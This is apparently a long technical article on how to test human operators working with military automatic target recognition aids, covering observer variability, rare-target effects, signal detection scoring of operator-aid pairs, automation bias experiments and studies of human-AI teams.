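NATO's *Definition of Nominal Static Range Performance for Thermal Imaging Systems* (1995) made this approach a shared way of stating an imager's performance. For a 50 percent chance of success, the figures are 1 line pair across the target for detection, 3 for recognition and 6 for identification. The target is a 2.3-metre square whose temperature differs from the background's by 2 degrees. Anyone stating a range must also say whether it assumes good or limited transmission through the air. At 3 km, about 55 percent of the target's signal gets through with good transmission and 5 percent with limited transmission. A parallel agreement for image intensifiers uses the same three line-pair figures.

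NATO makes generous assumptions about the observer. It specifies a task with "no search", in which the target is already in the field of view and the observer has infinite time to find it. The conditions don't cover false alarms, fatigue or a second task. They are reasonable for comparing cameras, which is the agreement's stated aim, but not for predicting how often a crew will be right at the advertised range.

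Real people do enter the calculation at an earlier stage, because the range depends on the imager's minimum resolvable temperature difference (MRTD), the smallest temperature difference that lets an observer make out a pattern of bars. ASTM (2022), the American standards body, therefore treats MRTD as a property of the "compound observer-thermal imaging system". NATO's *Measurement of the Minimum Resolvable Temperature Difference (MRTD) of Thermal Cameras* set out how to measure it until NATO withdrew the document in 2013. A Lithuanian laboratory that offers measurements to this standard requires at least three observers and three measurements from each (FTMC's *Minimum Resolvable Temperature Difference (MRTD)*).

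When people are asked to say when they can see the bars, the result depends partly on their criterion, since a bold observer will claim to see them sooner. *Psychophysical Considerations in Measuring MRTD with Staring Arrays*, a British report, attributes part of the large variation in MRTD data to inconsistent biases of this kind. The Dutch institute TNO developed an alternative in which observers look at triangles and report which way they point, so boldness doesn't improve their score. Bijl, Reynolds and colleagues (2011) compared its results with the Army's historical observer data, partly because the TTP metric had no laboratory or field test of its own. The same approach works for operators. "Which of these six vehicles is it?" is a better test of sensitivity than "Are you sure it's a tank?", although only the second kind of question shows how much evidence an operator wants.

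### How much trained observers differ

An average detection rate can mislead when many observers are looking for many targets. Two of the Army's combat simulations, JANUS and CASTFOREM, could start from the same average chance of detecting a target. JANUS treated all observers as equally good, so chance determined who saw the target, while CASTFOREM ranked them strictly, so the better ones saw it and the worse ones did not. When an Army analyst tried both assumptions in idealised marches, one side was completely destroyed under the first, but the two forces marched through each other under the second.

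Silk (1997), in *Modeling the Observer in Target Acquisition*, used Army test data to find out which assumption was closer to the truth. In one test 17 observers searched for 313 targets, and in another 22 observers searched for 275. Neither assumption held. Some people were clearly better than others, but they still missed targets that weaker observers found. Silk therefore gave every observer a skill value s and every target an ease value t, and modelled the chance of a detection as

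1 / (1 + e^−(s + t))

The model predicts that if observers detect a target half the time on average, someone at the 90th percentile of skill detects it 75 percent of the time, and someone at the 10th percentile 25 percent. For a target detected 80 percent of the time on average, the figures are about 95 and 65 percent. These are large differences among people looking at identical pictures. The model isn't perfect, as the ranking of observers shifted a little between kinds of background. It also includes chance variation about a third larger than the differences in skill, so a handful of trials reveals little about any one operator.

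Much of the difference lies in how readily people call something a target. Silk (1995), in *A Model of False Alarms in Target Acquisition by Human Observers*, analysed tests in which participants marked every possible target and rated their confidence in each mark from 0 to 100 percent. Those who found more targets generally raised more false alarms too. Some people's fully confident answers had the same hit rates and false-alarm rates as other people's zero-confidence answers. Silk concluded that observers varied much more in criterion than in sensitivity, although he could not compute an ordinary d′ because the tests were free searches. Ranking operators by hits alone will tend to favour those who call targets most readily. Silk suggested that training or feedback might bring observers' criteria closer together.

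Researchers know much less about where these differences come from. Sjaardema and colleagues collected nearly 100 documents on the Johnson criteria and related work, and found none that fully modelled or measured the variation between observers. They report that individual scores ranged from 50 to 97 percent in a 1969 experiment on recognising letters and digits. They also cite a 2008 study of airport X-ray screening, in which human factors such as age and hours of training together explained 69 percent of the variation in detecting threats, with age having a fairly small effect. However, searching luggage is very different from recognising tanks in thermal images, and their history gives no comparable figure for military observers.

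Experience may change an observer's criterion for responding more than the ability to see. In tests from 1995, military observers tended to respond as soon as something appeared, while civilians waited until they were certain. Asking soldiers which factors matter is not a reliable substitute for measuring their effects. In a 1994 survey, soldiers rated the importance of training, stress, combat experience and other factors, and their answers changed significantly when the researcher repeated the questions later.

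Eyesight is the least documented of the three. The TTP calculation uses a standard formula for the human eye at each display brightness, so a soldier with poor contrast vision gets the same prediction as one with excellent vision. Silk deliberately did not try to predict skill from eyesight, training or experience. Because the evidence is thin and the test itself may be their best source of data, testers would do well to measure each operator's contrast vision and record when that person last trained on vehicles.

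### When targets are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005 with volunteers who searched cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did.

Fleck and Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of these misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing the "no target" key. When they let participants correct their answers, the effect largely disappeared. But in 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that in harder searches people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Slips probably explain some of the misses in easy tasks, but judging poor thermal images is rarely easy.

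In most experiments, professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a study reported in 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When six radiologists later reviewed the same cases in a session where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12 percent. In the same year, Wolfe and colleagues published results from 125 newly trained American airport screeners, who also found more threats when threats were common.

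An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results, but they are compatible if rarity mainly raises the criterion and leaves sensitivity alone. In 2003 Gur and colleagues varied the share of abnormal chest images between 2 and 28 percent and found no significant effect on readers' accuracy. They measured accuracy by the area under a curve of hits against false alarms, which, like d′, does not change when people only become more reluctant to say "yes". Their lowest rate was also well above the rates in real screening, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

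Military data show that expectations can strongly affect how often observers raise false alarms, though the data don't isolate the effect of rarity. In one of the Army tests that Silk analysed, about 85 percent of the images contained exactly one target, and the 36 observers learned to expect one. Researchers had made some of the vehicles less conspicuous without changing the background. The better hidden the vehicle was, the more false alarms observers raised on the same background, apparently because they kept looking for the target they expected. In another test, where most images held three to seven targets, false alarms were about 20 times as frequent. This comparison is weaker because the second test used photographs of a scale model instead of real infrared images. Silk still thought expectation was the main cause, and called for a new kind of test in which researchers control what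 observers expect.

### Why a half-and-half test set misleads

Testers like sets in which half the images contain targets, because this balance gives them as many chances as possible to measure both misses and false alarms. Operators seldom encounter targets that often. For the Patriot crews of 2003, friendly flights outnumbered missiles by thousands to one.

Suppose that Crew A from the earlier example earned its hit rate of 90 percent and false-alarm rate of 10 percent on a test set in which half the objects were targets. Suppose also that in the field, where targets are rarer, its criterion rises from 0 to 0.76 with no change in sensitivity. Its hit rate drops to 70 percent and its false-alarm rate to 2 percent, so it now misses 30 percent of the targets instead of 10 percent. Percentage correct would hide this, because among 1,000 objects of which 100 are targets, the crew's score would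 rise from 90 to 95 percent. The size of the criterion shift is only an illustration, but the threefold rise in the miss rate is about what we would expect from the radiologists' results.

The baseline and the aided trials must therefore contain the same share of targets. If testers measured operators alone on a half-and-half set and then with the aid on a realistic patrol, the aid could get the blame for misses that rarity caused. The opposite arrangement would flatter it. Even with equal shares, a half-and-half test can hide a benefit, since an aid that reminds operators to look may matter most when they have nearly stopped expecting anything. (How rare targets affect the value of the aid's own alerts is a separate calculation, which belongs with the scoring of the pair.)

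Testing only at the real target rate is often impractical. With one target per hundred images, each operator would have to view 5,000 images to see 50 targets. A workable compromise is to use a long set with few targets, to measure the criterion operators adopt when they expect few, and a shorter set in which half the images contain targets, to get a good estimate of sensitivity. The long set should come first. After a burst of frequent threats with feedback, Wolfe's airport screeners found more threats in a low-prevalence session than they had before the burst, so a warm-up full of targets can make operators look more vigilant than they will be on an ordinary shift. For the same reason, testers should tell operators no more about how many targets to expect than a real briefing would.

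## Scoring the operator and the aid together

Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are targets, and the aid has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. The aid classifies 950 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly. It flags 19 of the 20 targets, but it also flags 49 of the other 980 vehicles, so only 19 of its 68 flags, or 28 percent, are correct. The aid is working as specified, but non-targets outnumber targets by 49 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false flags than true ones.

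An operator then reviews the flagged vehicles. Working alone, this operator has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, like Crew A in the earlier example. If the operator judges every flagged vehicle independently, they accept about 17 targets and 5 non-targets, so 78 percent of the accepted flags are right. If they accept half of the flags unchecked and judge only the rest, they accept about 18 targets and 27 non-targets, so only 40 percent are right.

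| | Targets called targets, of 20 | Others called targets, of 980 | Share of "target" calls that are right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 18 | 98 | 16% | 2.56 |
| Aid alone | 19 | 49 | 28% | 3.29 |
| Operator checks every flag | 17 | 5 | 78% | 3.63 |
| Operator checks half the flags | 18 | 27 | 40% | 3.21 |

The aid is equally accurate in the last two rows, and the operator sees equally well. But the target reports a commander receives are correct about four times in five in one row and two times in five in the other.

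The pair that checks half the flags has a slightly lower d′ than the aid alone. It cuts false alarms from 49 to 27, but the manufacturer could have cut them to about 23, without anyone checking flags, by raising the aid's threshold until it flagged 18 targets, as the pair does. The operator who checks every flag does improve on the aid. That pair flags 17 targets with 5 false alarms, while the aid alone would raise about 12 false alarms to flag as many.

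Percentage correct is misleading again, since the careless pair gets 97 percent of the vehicles right and an operator who never calls anything a target gets 98 percent. A test set with 500 targets among 1,000 vehicles would also hide the problem, because 99 percent of the careful operator's accepted flags would be right, compared with 97 percent of the careless operator's. That difference of two points would be nearly forty points for a commander in the field.

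### When the operator and the aid fail on the same images

These figures come from multiplying the aid's rates by the operator's. This is valid only if their errors are independent, meaning that the operator is no more likely to misjudge a non-target that the aid misclassified than any other non-target, and likewise for targets.

This assumption can easily fail on real images. Suppose many of the 49 false flags are tracked excavators, and the operator mistakes half of the 49 for tanks. The operator's overall false-alarm rate can still be 0.10, because most of the other 931 non-targets are easy. Suppose also that the one target the aid misses is one of the two the operator would miss. An operator who carefully checks every flag then accepts 18 targets and about 25 non-targets, so 42 percent of the accepted flags are correct.

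A careful operator who mistakes excavators for tanks can produce almost the same result as one who skips half the checks. A tester who had only the combined results for operator and aid might order the crew to be more diligent when it needs a better sensor. Unaided trials on the same vehicles would reveal the difference, since the careful operator would mistake the excavators for tanks even without the aid's flags.

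Evidence from face recognition suggests that people and algorithms share some difficulties, but far from all. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, and compared their answers with an algorithm's similarity scores. When the photographs did show the same person, people did better on pairs that the algorithm scored as more alike, with a correlation of 0.56. When they showed different people, higher similarity scores went with more human mistakes, but the correlation was only 0.27 in size. Some pairs were easy for the algorithm but most people got them wrong, and other pairs were close to its threshold but gave people little trouble.

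### Three yardsticks

Testers can compare the operator and aid working together with the operator alone, the aid alone, or the best possible result from combining the two.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use the term human augmentation for cases where a human and an AI together outperform the human alone. They accept it as a useful measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, as they often do in targeting. But a good aid makes this test easy to pass. In the drone example, the aid's d′ is 3.29 and the operator's is 2.56, so an operator could pass by accepting every flag without looking.

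If the operator and the aid together score higher than the aid alone, the human check improves the result. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, argue that a pair should outperform either partner alone, since a person who approves everything corrects none of the aid's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues use the same standard, which they call synergy. Comparing the pair with the better partner matters because a poor aid is easy to beat.

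The most demanding comparison is with an ideal combination, which weighs the operator's impression and the aid's score for each vehicle by how reliable each source is. If their errors are independent, its sensitivity is

d′(best) = √(d′(operator)² + d′(aid)²)

For the drone example this gives √(2.56² + 3.29²) = 4.17. An ideal combination of operator and aid that found 17 targets would raise about one false alarm, while the operator who checks every flag raises five. That operator loses information because a flag doesn't show whether the aid was nearly certain or barely over its threshold, and because the operator never looks at the vehicles without flags.

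Shared errors lower this ceiling. If r is the correlation between the operator's impressions and the aid's scores, among targets and among non-targets alike, then

d′(best)² = [d′(operator)² + d′(aid)² − 2r × d′(operator) × d′(aid)] / (1 − r²)

With r at 0.5, the best possible d′ falls from 4.17 to 3.46. At 0.78 it falls to 3.29, the same as the aid alone, so the operator would add nothing even if the two were combined perfectly. Testers need an estimate of r to tell whether a pair that scores well below 4.17 is using its information badly or had little extra information to use.

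### Experiments with military images

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) describes an Air Force experiment that shows how an average can hide both help and harm. Twelve volunteers viewed 180 radar images, each containing a Scud missile launcher, a similar-looking truck and a van. They saw every image twice, once plain and once with boxes around an algorithm's four strongest candidates. They had to click on the launcher and rate their confidence from 1 to 6.

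They found the launcher 79 percent of the time with the boxes and 79 percent without, and took about 5.5 seconds either way. Only their confidence rose, from 4.1 to 4.4. The boxes mattered more when the researchers split the aided images into three equal groups:

| Boxes on the image | Launcher found | Average time for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (all images) | 79% | 5.5 s |
| Four, all false | 71% | 8.3 s |
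| Launcher and truck boxed, two others false | 80% | 5.0 s |
| All three vehicles boxed, one other false | 88% | 4.2 s |

See and colleagues' comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that an aid whose boxes are all false is worse than no aid, though the conclusion may be right. The unaided figure of 79 percent covers all 180 images, while each aided figure covers only 60. Images on which the algorithm boxed no vehicle may also have been harder for people. On open ground, however, they seem to have been easier, since the volunteers found every launcher there when all the boxes were false but only 86 percent when all three vehicles had boxes, and false boxes are very unlikely to have helped. The volunteers had also seen the same images without boxes, so the researchers could have split the unaided answers into the same three groups to separate the effect of the boxes from the difficulty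 of the images.

A more confident report helps a commander only if it is also more likely to be right, so the rise in confidence deserves more suspicion than See and colleagues gave it when they called it a benefit. In the most cluttered terrain, volunteers rated their confidence at 4.3 when the launcher and truck had boxes, and found the launcher 53 percent of the time. On plain images of that terrain, they rated their confidence at 3.1 and found the launcher 63 percent of the time, though the groups of images again differ.

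The experiment has other limits. None of the volunteers had used radar operationally. Every image contained a launcher, so the test measured how well people locate a target they know is there, not whether they notice one. The experiment also yields no proper score for the aid alone, because the algorithm offered four candidates and never picked one.

Most of the earlier studies that See and colleagues review found that operators were more accurate with an aid than without one. In one, by Jauer and colleagues (1986), people designated the right target 67 percent of the time without an aid. They did no better with an aid that produced three false alarms per image, but reached 90 percent with an aid that produced one. See and colleagues concluded from such results that aids help when they have a hit rate of at least 70 percent and no more than four false alarms per image. Testers shouldn't treat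 these figures as a general threshold, because *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) found that the reliability at which an aid started to help varied substantially with the outcome measured.

Professional analysts responded to an aid mainly by changing their criterion. In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) tested 12 radar-image experts from the Israeli Air Force. The researchers told the experts what share of the objects boxed by the aid were real targets (80, 50 or 33 percent), and matched each set of boxed images with mirror images that had no boxes.

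| Share of boxes that were right | Hit rate, without → with aid | False-alarm rate, without → with aid |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.58 → 0.71 | 0.18 → 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| 33% | 0.66 → 0.52 | 0.26 → 0.21 |

Hits and false alarms both rose with the most reliable aid and fell with the least reliable one, and reliability had no significant effect on the change in sensitivity (d′). With 12 analysts, the experiment could have missed a modest change. Setter and colleagues argue that the shift could still be useful if the aid gave a separate confidence level for each object. Analysts could then be readier to say "target" only where the aid was probably right, which would improve their sensitivity.

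Canadian experiments had more favourable results. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes this work by Justin Hollands of Defence Research and Development Canada, Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and their colleagues. A soldier stood among screens that simulated a battlefield and looked through the sight of a modified rifle, which showed yellow boxes around some targets. The researchers made the simulated aid better at detecting friends than enemies and told the soldiers how reliable it was, usually between 50 and 100 percent. Hollands reported that soldiers detected targets much better with the aid, whatever its bias. Those who knew about the bias also tended to identify targets in line with it.

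Boxes may well have helped more here than in the Air Force experiment because soldiers who scan several screens for moving targets can miss one entirely, whereas the Air Force volunteers had a single still image and unlimited time. Jamieson concludes that an aid needn't be as good as a soldier to be useful. The formula for the ideal combination supports this, since even an aid with a d′ of only 1 could raise the drone operator's 2.56 to 2.75. But Motherboard gives no hit or false-alarm rates, so its account supports only the claim that soldiers did better with the aid than without it, and can't show how much the soldiers added to the boxes.

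### Face matching, where pairs fall short of the algorithm

Face matching allows a cleaner comparison, because the person and the algorithm answer the same question about the same photographs. In five experiments, Carragher and Hancock had participants judge 84 pairs of photographs alone and another 84 after seeing the answer of a simulated algorithm. The simulation was based on a real algorithm that had made no mistakes on these photographs, so the researchers added some. Control groups who judged both sets without help did not improve. Carragher and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with 160 people and an easier set of faces. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

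| Experiment | Algorithm alone | People alone | People with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-or-different answers | 97.6 | 75 | 83 |
| Answers with similarity scores | 97.6 | 76 | 87 |
| Less accurate algorithm | 92.9 | 77 | 84 |
| The same, accuracy not disclosed | 92.9 | 74 | 81 |
| Poor algorithm | 54.8 | 74 | 74 |
| Later experiment, easier faces | 95 | 82 | 91 |

Every good algorithm improved people's accuracy, but people working with one were always less accurate than the algorithm would have been alone. They accepted some of its mistakes and overruled many of its correct answers, even when the researchers had told them how accurate it was. People who used the poor algorithm were much more accurate than it was, but using it did not improve their accuracy.

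Shared errors can't fully explain the shortfall. In one experiment, Carragher and Hancock made the algorithm err only on the pairs that people found easiest, which more than 89 percent had got right alone. These errors should have been easy to catch, but participants often left them uncorrected.

In the experiment in the table's first row, people's average d′ rose from 1.67 to 2.34 with the algorithm's help, while the algorithm alone scored 3.96. If people's errors had been independent of the algorithm's, an ideal combination of their answers would have reached about 4.3. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) compared the same data with several statistical models of how people might combine the algorithm's answers with their own. Aided performance was closest to the predictions of the least efficient models.

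Individual results again differed in ways the average does not show. Of the 160 people in the later experiment, 37 beat the algorithm's 95 percent accuracy, and 15 of those made no mistakes. Another 37 matched the algorithm, but they did so in different ways. Eight accepted every answer, while eight others corrected both of the algorithm's errors but overruled two correct answers. Each person saw only 40 aided pairs, and the algorithm was wrong on just two of them, so some of the perfect scores may have been luck.

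All the participants were members of the public recruited online. Trained image analysts may do better, although the Israeli experts' results give no strong reason to expect it.

### What larger collections of experiments show

The pattern extends well beyond faces. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. On average, human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever partner was better alone.

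The pair's performance depended heavily on which partner was better. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46, but when the AI outperformed people, the pair fell 0.54 short of the AI. Much of this is probably because a person made the final decision in over 95 percent of the systems. To do well, a strong operator with a weak aid only has to take some good advice, while a weak operator with a strong aid has to accept the aid's answer nearly every time, even when it looks wrong.

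In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) turned to generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers with 1,955 results. Human-AI pairs outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever partner was better alone. Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. The review suggests that more capable AI has not removed the shortfall, but it excluded simple classifiers, so it provides little direct evidence about target recognition.

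Neither average can predict how a particular gunner or analyst will do. The experiments differ greatly in their tasks, participants and measures, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their samples may not represent AI as people use it outside the laboratory. The results give good reason not to assume that an operator and an aid together will outperform the better of the two alone, but they are a poor basis for estimating the size of the difference.

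### When pairs do gain

The 2024 review includes two tasks from one set of experiments in which the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time. On images of birds, people alone scored 81 percent and people working with the AI scored 90 percent, better than either alone. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent and people working with the AI scored 69 percent, worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

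The scores are consistent with that explanation. If errors were independent, the person and the AI would both be wrong on about 5 percent of the birds, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would score 95 percent. The pair came close to that score on the birds but fell far short of the equivalent figure for the hotel reviews, 88 percent. A crew that knows its vehicles well may resemble the people who judged birds, at least where it can see enough to use that knowledge.

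Pairs also gain more when the AI's confidence is informative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were all right 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more often people using the advice did better than either they or the AI did alone. But informative scores aren't always enough. In Carragher and Hancock's experiment with similarity scores, the algorithm made only two errors, which left little room to improve. Both were the answers closest to its threshold, yet the scores brought no significant improvement over plain answers.

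Dividing a task between the person and the AI may also help. Pairs that did this performed better in the 2026 review, but this is only an association. The 2024 review found just three experiments that had assigned separate parts in advance, too few to show a reliable gain.

In the drone example, the aid searches 1,000 vehicles and the operator judges only the 68 it flags. The aid misses one of the 20 targets, so the operator can find at most 19. If the operator also searched the other 932 vehicles with the usual criterion, the chance of finding the missed target would be 90 percent, but there would be about 93 extra false alarms. With a stricter criterion for unflagged vehicles, one that mistakes 1 percent of non-targets for targets, the operator would find it about 60 percent of the time and add only 9 false alarms.

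## Testing whether operators accept wrong advice or reject right advice

An operator can lose accuracy by accepting an aid's wrong answers or by rejecting its right ones, and a final score doesn't show which happened. Testers can separate the two by asking for a judgement before and after the advice. In this judge-advise-judge design, the operator judges whether an aircraft is friend or enemy, sees the aid's answer, and then keeps or changes the first answer.

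| First answer | Aid's advice | Operator keeps the first answer | Operator switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct, and no evidence about reliance | An error the aid did not suggest |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong advice rejected | Error of commission |
| Wrong | Right | Right advice rejected | Mistake corrected |
| Wrong | Wrong | Both wrong | Correct, against the advice |

Reliance shows up only when the aid disagrees with the operator. That gives two rates:

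over-reliance = switches to wrong advice / cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

under-reliance = refusals of right advice / cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

Suppose an operator who is right 80 percent of the time alone judges 200 aircraft, and the aid is wrong on 40 of them. If their errors are independent, the operator's own judgment will be right on 32 of the aircraft the aid gets wrong, and wrong on 32 of those it gets right. If the operator switches to the aid's wrong answer in 8 of the first 32 cases and rejects its right answer in 16 of the second 32, the over-reliance rate is 25 percent and the under-reliance rate is 50 percent. Overall accuracy rises from 80 to 84 percent, but neither rate can be calculated from that change alone.

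A test should count only cases in which the operator could have checked the aid's answer. If branches hide everything that distinguishes a tank from an excavator, it is reasonable for the operator to accept the aid's answer, and whether it turns out right is luck. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave people three features for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wingtips and the shape of the tail. Some of their harder images hid one feature completely, so a later analysis of over-reliance used only the easier images.

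Testers can find out in advance which images are checkable by showing them, without the aid or a time limit, to operators who won't take part in the test. Unclear images should stay in the session, because real sensors produce plenty of them, but testers should score those by whether the operator reports doubt or asks for another look. Testers can also vary how much operators can see. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), twelve military police soldiers took part in live-fire scenarios wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light.

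Some trials should let participants answer a second time without advice, since people sometimes change their minds simply because they get another chance. Horowitz and Kahn's control condition could not measure this, because participants were told that their team could not reach them and were not allowed to change their first answer.

### Showing the advice from the start

The judge-advise-judge design asks operators for a first judgement before showing them the system's advice. In the field, the system's box around an object is usually on the screen before the operator has formed a view. Asking for a first judgement makes operators inspect every object, including those where an over-reliant operator would have accepted the advice without checking, and gives them an answer to defend. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also saw a reminder of their first answer next to the advice. Compared with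 ordinary use, the design probably understates over-reliance and overstates how often operators reject right advice.

Showing the advice from the start is closer to real use, but testers then cannot know what each operator would have answered without it, so they have to compare groups. One group sees an excavator with no advice, another sees it with the correct label, and a third sees it with the label "tank". If 20 percent call it a tank without advice and 45 percent do so with the wrong label, the label accounts for the 25 percentage point increase, but testers cannot tell which individual mistakes it caused.

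The operator's criterion offers another measure. An operator who uses the aid will need less evidence to say "target" inside a box than outside one, and signal detection theory gives the ideal size of the difference. If the operator's errors and the aid's are independent, and H and F are the aid's hit and false-alarm rates, then

ideal difference in criterion = ln[H(1 − F) / (F(1 − H))] / d′(operator)

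For the aid in the drone example (H = 0.95, F = 0.05) and an operator with a d′ of 2.56, the ideal difference in criterion between boxed and unboxed vehicles is 5.89 / 2.56, or 2.3. An operator whose criterion hardly differs is ignoring useful advice, while one whose criterion differs by 4 is giving the boxes too much weight. The ideal difference would be smaller if the operator and the aid tended to make the same errors. The estimate needs many trials of each kind, so it suits groups better than individuals.

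Testers can use both designs, but sessions with the advice on screen from the start should come first and provide the main score. A shorter judge-advise-judge session can follow, to show whether the losses come from operators accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice. Running it first could teach operators a habit of checking that they would carry into the main sessions.

### Planting errors in the aid's output

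Because an aid may err rarely, as Patriot did, testers create errors by taking recorded or simulated scenes whose contents they know and altering what the aid displays. These wrong outputs, called seeded errors, should copy mistakes that the aid really makes. If it has mistaken excavators for tanks, the test should include excavators labelled as tanks, with the confidence scores the aid gives in such cases. An absurd error, such as a bus labelled as a submarine, would mainly test whether the operator was paying attention.

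Testers should show each image with right advice to some operators and wrong advice to others. Otherwise the wrong advice might fall on harder images, and testers would mistake the effect of difficulty for the effect of the advice. Operators should know as much about the aid as a unit in the field would, perhaps including its false-alarm rate, but not when it will be wrong.

The number of seeded errors is a compromise, because too many teach operators to distrust an aid that they would trust in service, while too few leave the result mostly to chance. Testers need about 175 wrong-advice cases per group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a group that follows wrong advice 8 percent of the time and one that follows it 18 percent of the time. If the aid is wrong on 5 percent of objects, each group must judge 3,500 objects. Twenty operators could share these,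 judging 175 objects each, about nine of them with a seeded error.

Even this is optimistic, because nine answers from one person provide less information than nine answers from different people. If a tenth of the variation in answers comes from lasting differences between operators, nine answers from one person provide about as much information as five independent ones, and the group needs 35 operators. Nine cases are also too few to assess an individual reliably. Someone who accepts one wrong label in four would still answer all nine correctly about one time in thirteen.

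To measure errors of omission, testers plant a different kind of error. They remove the aid's box from a real target, count how often operators miss that target, and compare the result with how often they miss it without the aid. Suppose operators miss 15 percent of a set of half-hidden vehicles when they work alone, and 40 percent when the aid is running but leaves those vehicles unmarked. The missing boxes then account for 25 percentage points of the 40 percent miss rate.

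Without planted cases, a test would include very few targets that the aid fails to mark. In the drone example, the aid missed one target in 1,000 vehicles. Testers could plant ten unmarked targets over a long session, far enough apart that operators don't start to think the aid can't detect targets. The judge-advise-judge design can also include unmarked targets if the operator searches first, then sees that the aid has marked nothing, and then gives a final answer.

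### Nine thousand people and ten aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn ran the judge-advise-judge design on a scale no military test is likely to match. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, the United States, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only city dwellers. Each person completed five practice rounds with feedback, then judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

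The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The survey described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing them. Whatever the description, the advice was right half the time, which is no better than chance on a two-way question, and participants had no way of knowing this.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the trials with advice. The adviser disagreed with them in about half of those trials. They had no obvious reason to change their answer when the adviser agreed, so the rate among disagreements was probably nearly twice as high.

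The chance that people switched after AI advice rose and then fell with their knowledge of AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. With other factors held constant, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 percent in the middle and 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know. On this account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and the best informed come closest to trusting it the right amount.

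The switching rate can't show the last part, because it counts good and bad switches alike. A fall from 25 to 16 percent could mean that participants accepted fewer wrong answers or refused more right ones. The top of the curve is also based on few people. Three quarters of the scores were below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

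The direction in which people switched is better evidence. Among those who had done badly in practice, about half of the switches that changed the result were corrections when AI background was lowest, compared with nearly 70 percent when it was highest. This suggests that knowing more about AI helped weaker performers decide when to take advice. However, this is an association, and people who know a lot about AI may also answer surveys more attentively.

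People who got all five practice aircraft right switched their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every one wrong. The perfect scorers switched about 20 percent of the time when the algorithm was described as well tested and 16 percent when it was described as still in testing. The description made little difference among the poor scorers.

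Horowitz and Kahn defended testing members of the public by arguing that relatively junior personnel would do this kind of identification, and that there was no reason to expect them to differ from anyone else. Their follow-up study found that military cadets differed from the public before seeing any advice.

### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, offering a small amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

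Cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, and the public 9.0 percent, in the easier trials with AI advice. The cadets' figure is based on just 20 errors, and the public's on 143.

These percentages understate the problem. Their denominators, 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, are about what one would expect if they include every easier trial with AI advice, even those where the advice was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. In a separate analysis, Kahn and colleagues kept only trials with wrong AI advice and adjusted for AI background, trust in AI, practice score, age and sex. The rates were then 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

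Even that denominator is too broad, because it includes people whose first answer was already wrong and matched the aid's, so they could not switch to it. A rough correction is possible if first answers in these trials were as accurate as during practice, when cadets scored 77 percent and the public 52 percent.

| Switches to wrong AI advice, as a share of: | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
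| Trials in which the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Trials in which the advice was wrong and the first answer right (rough estimate) | 35% | 11% |

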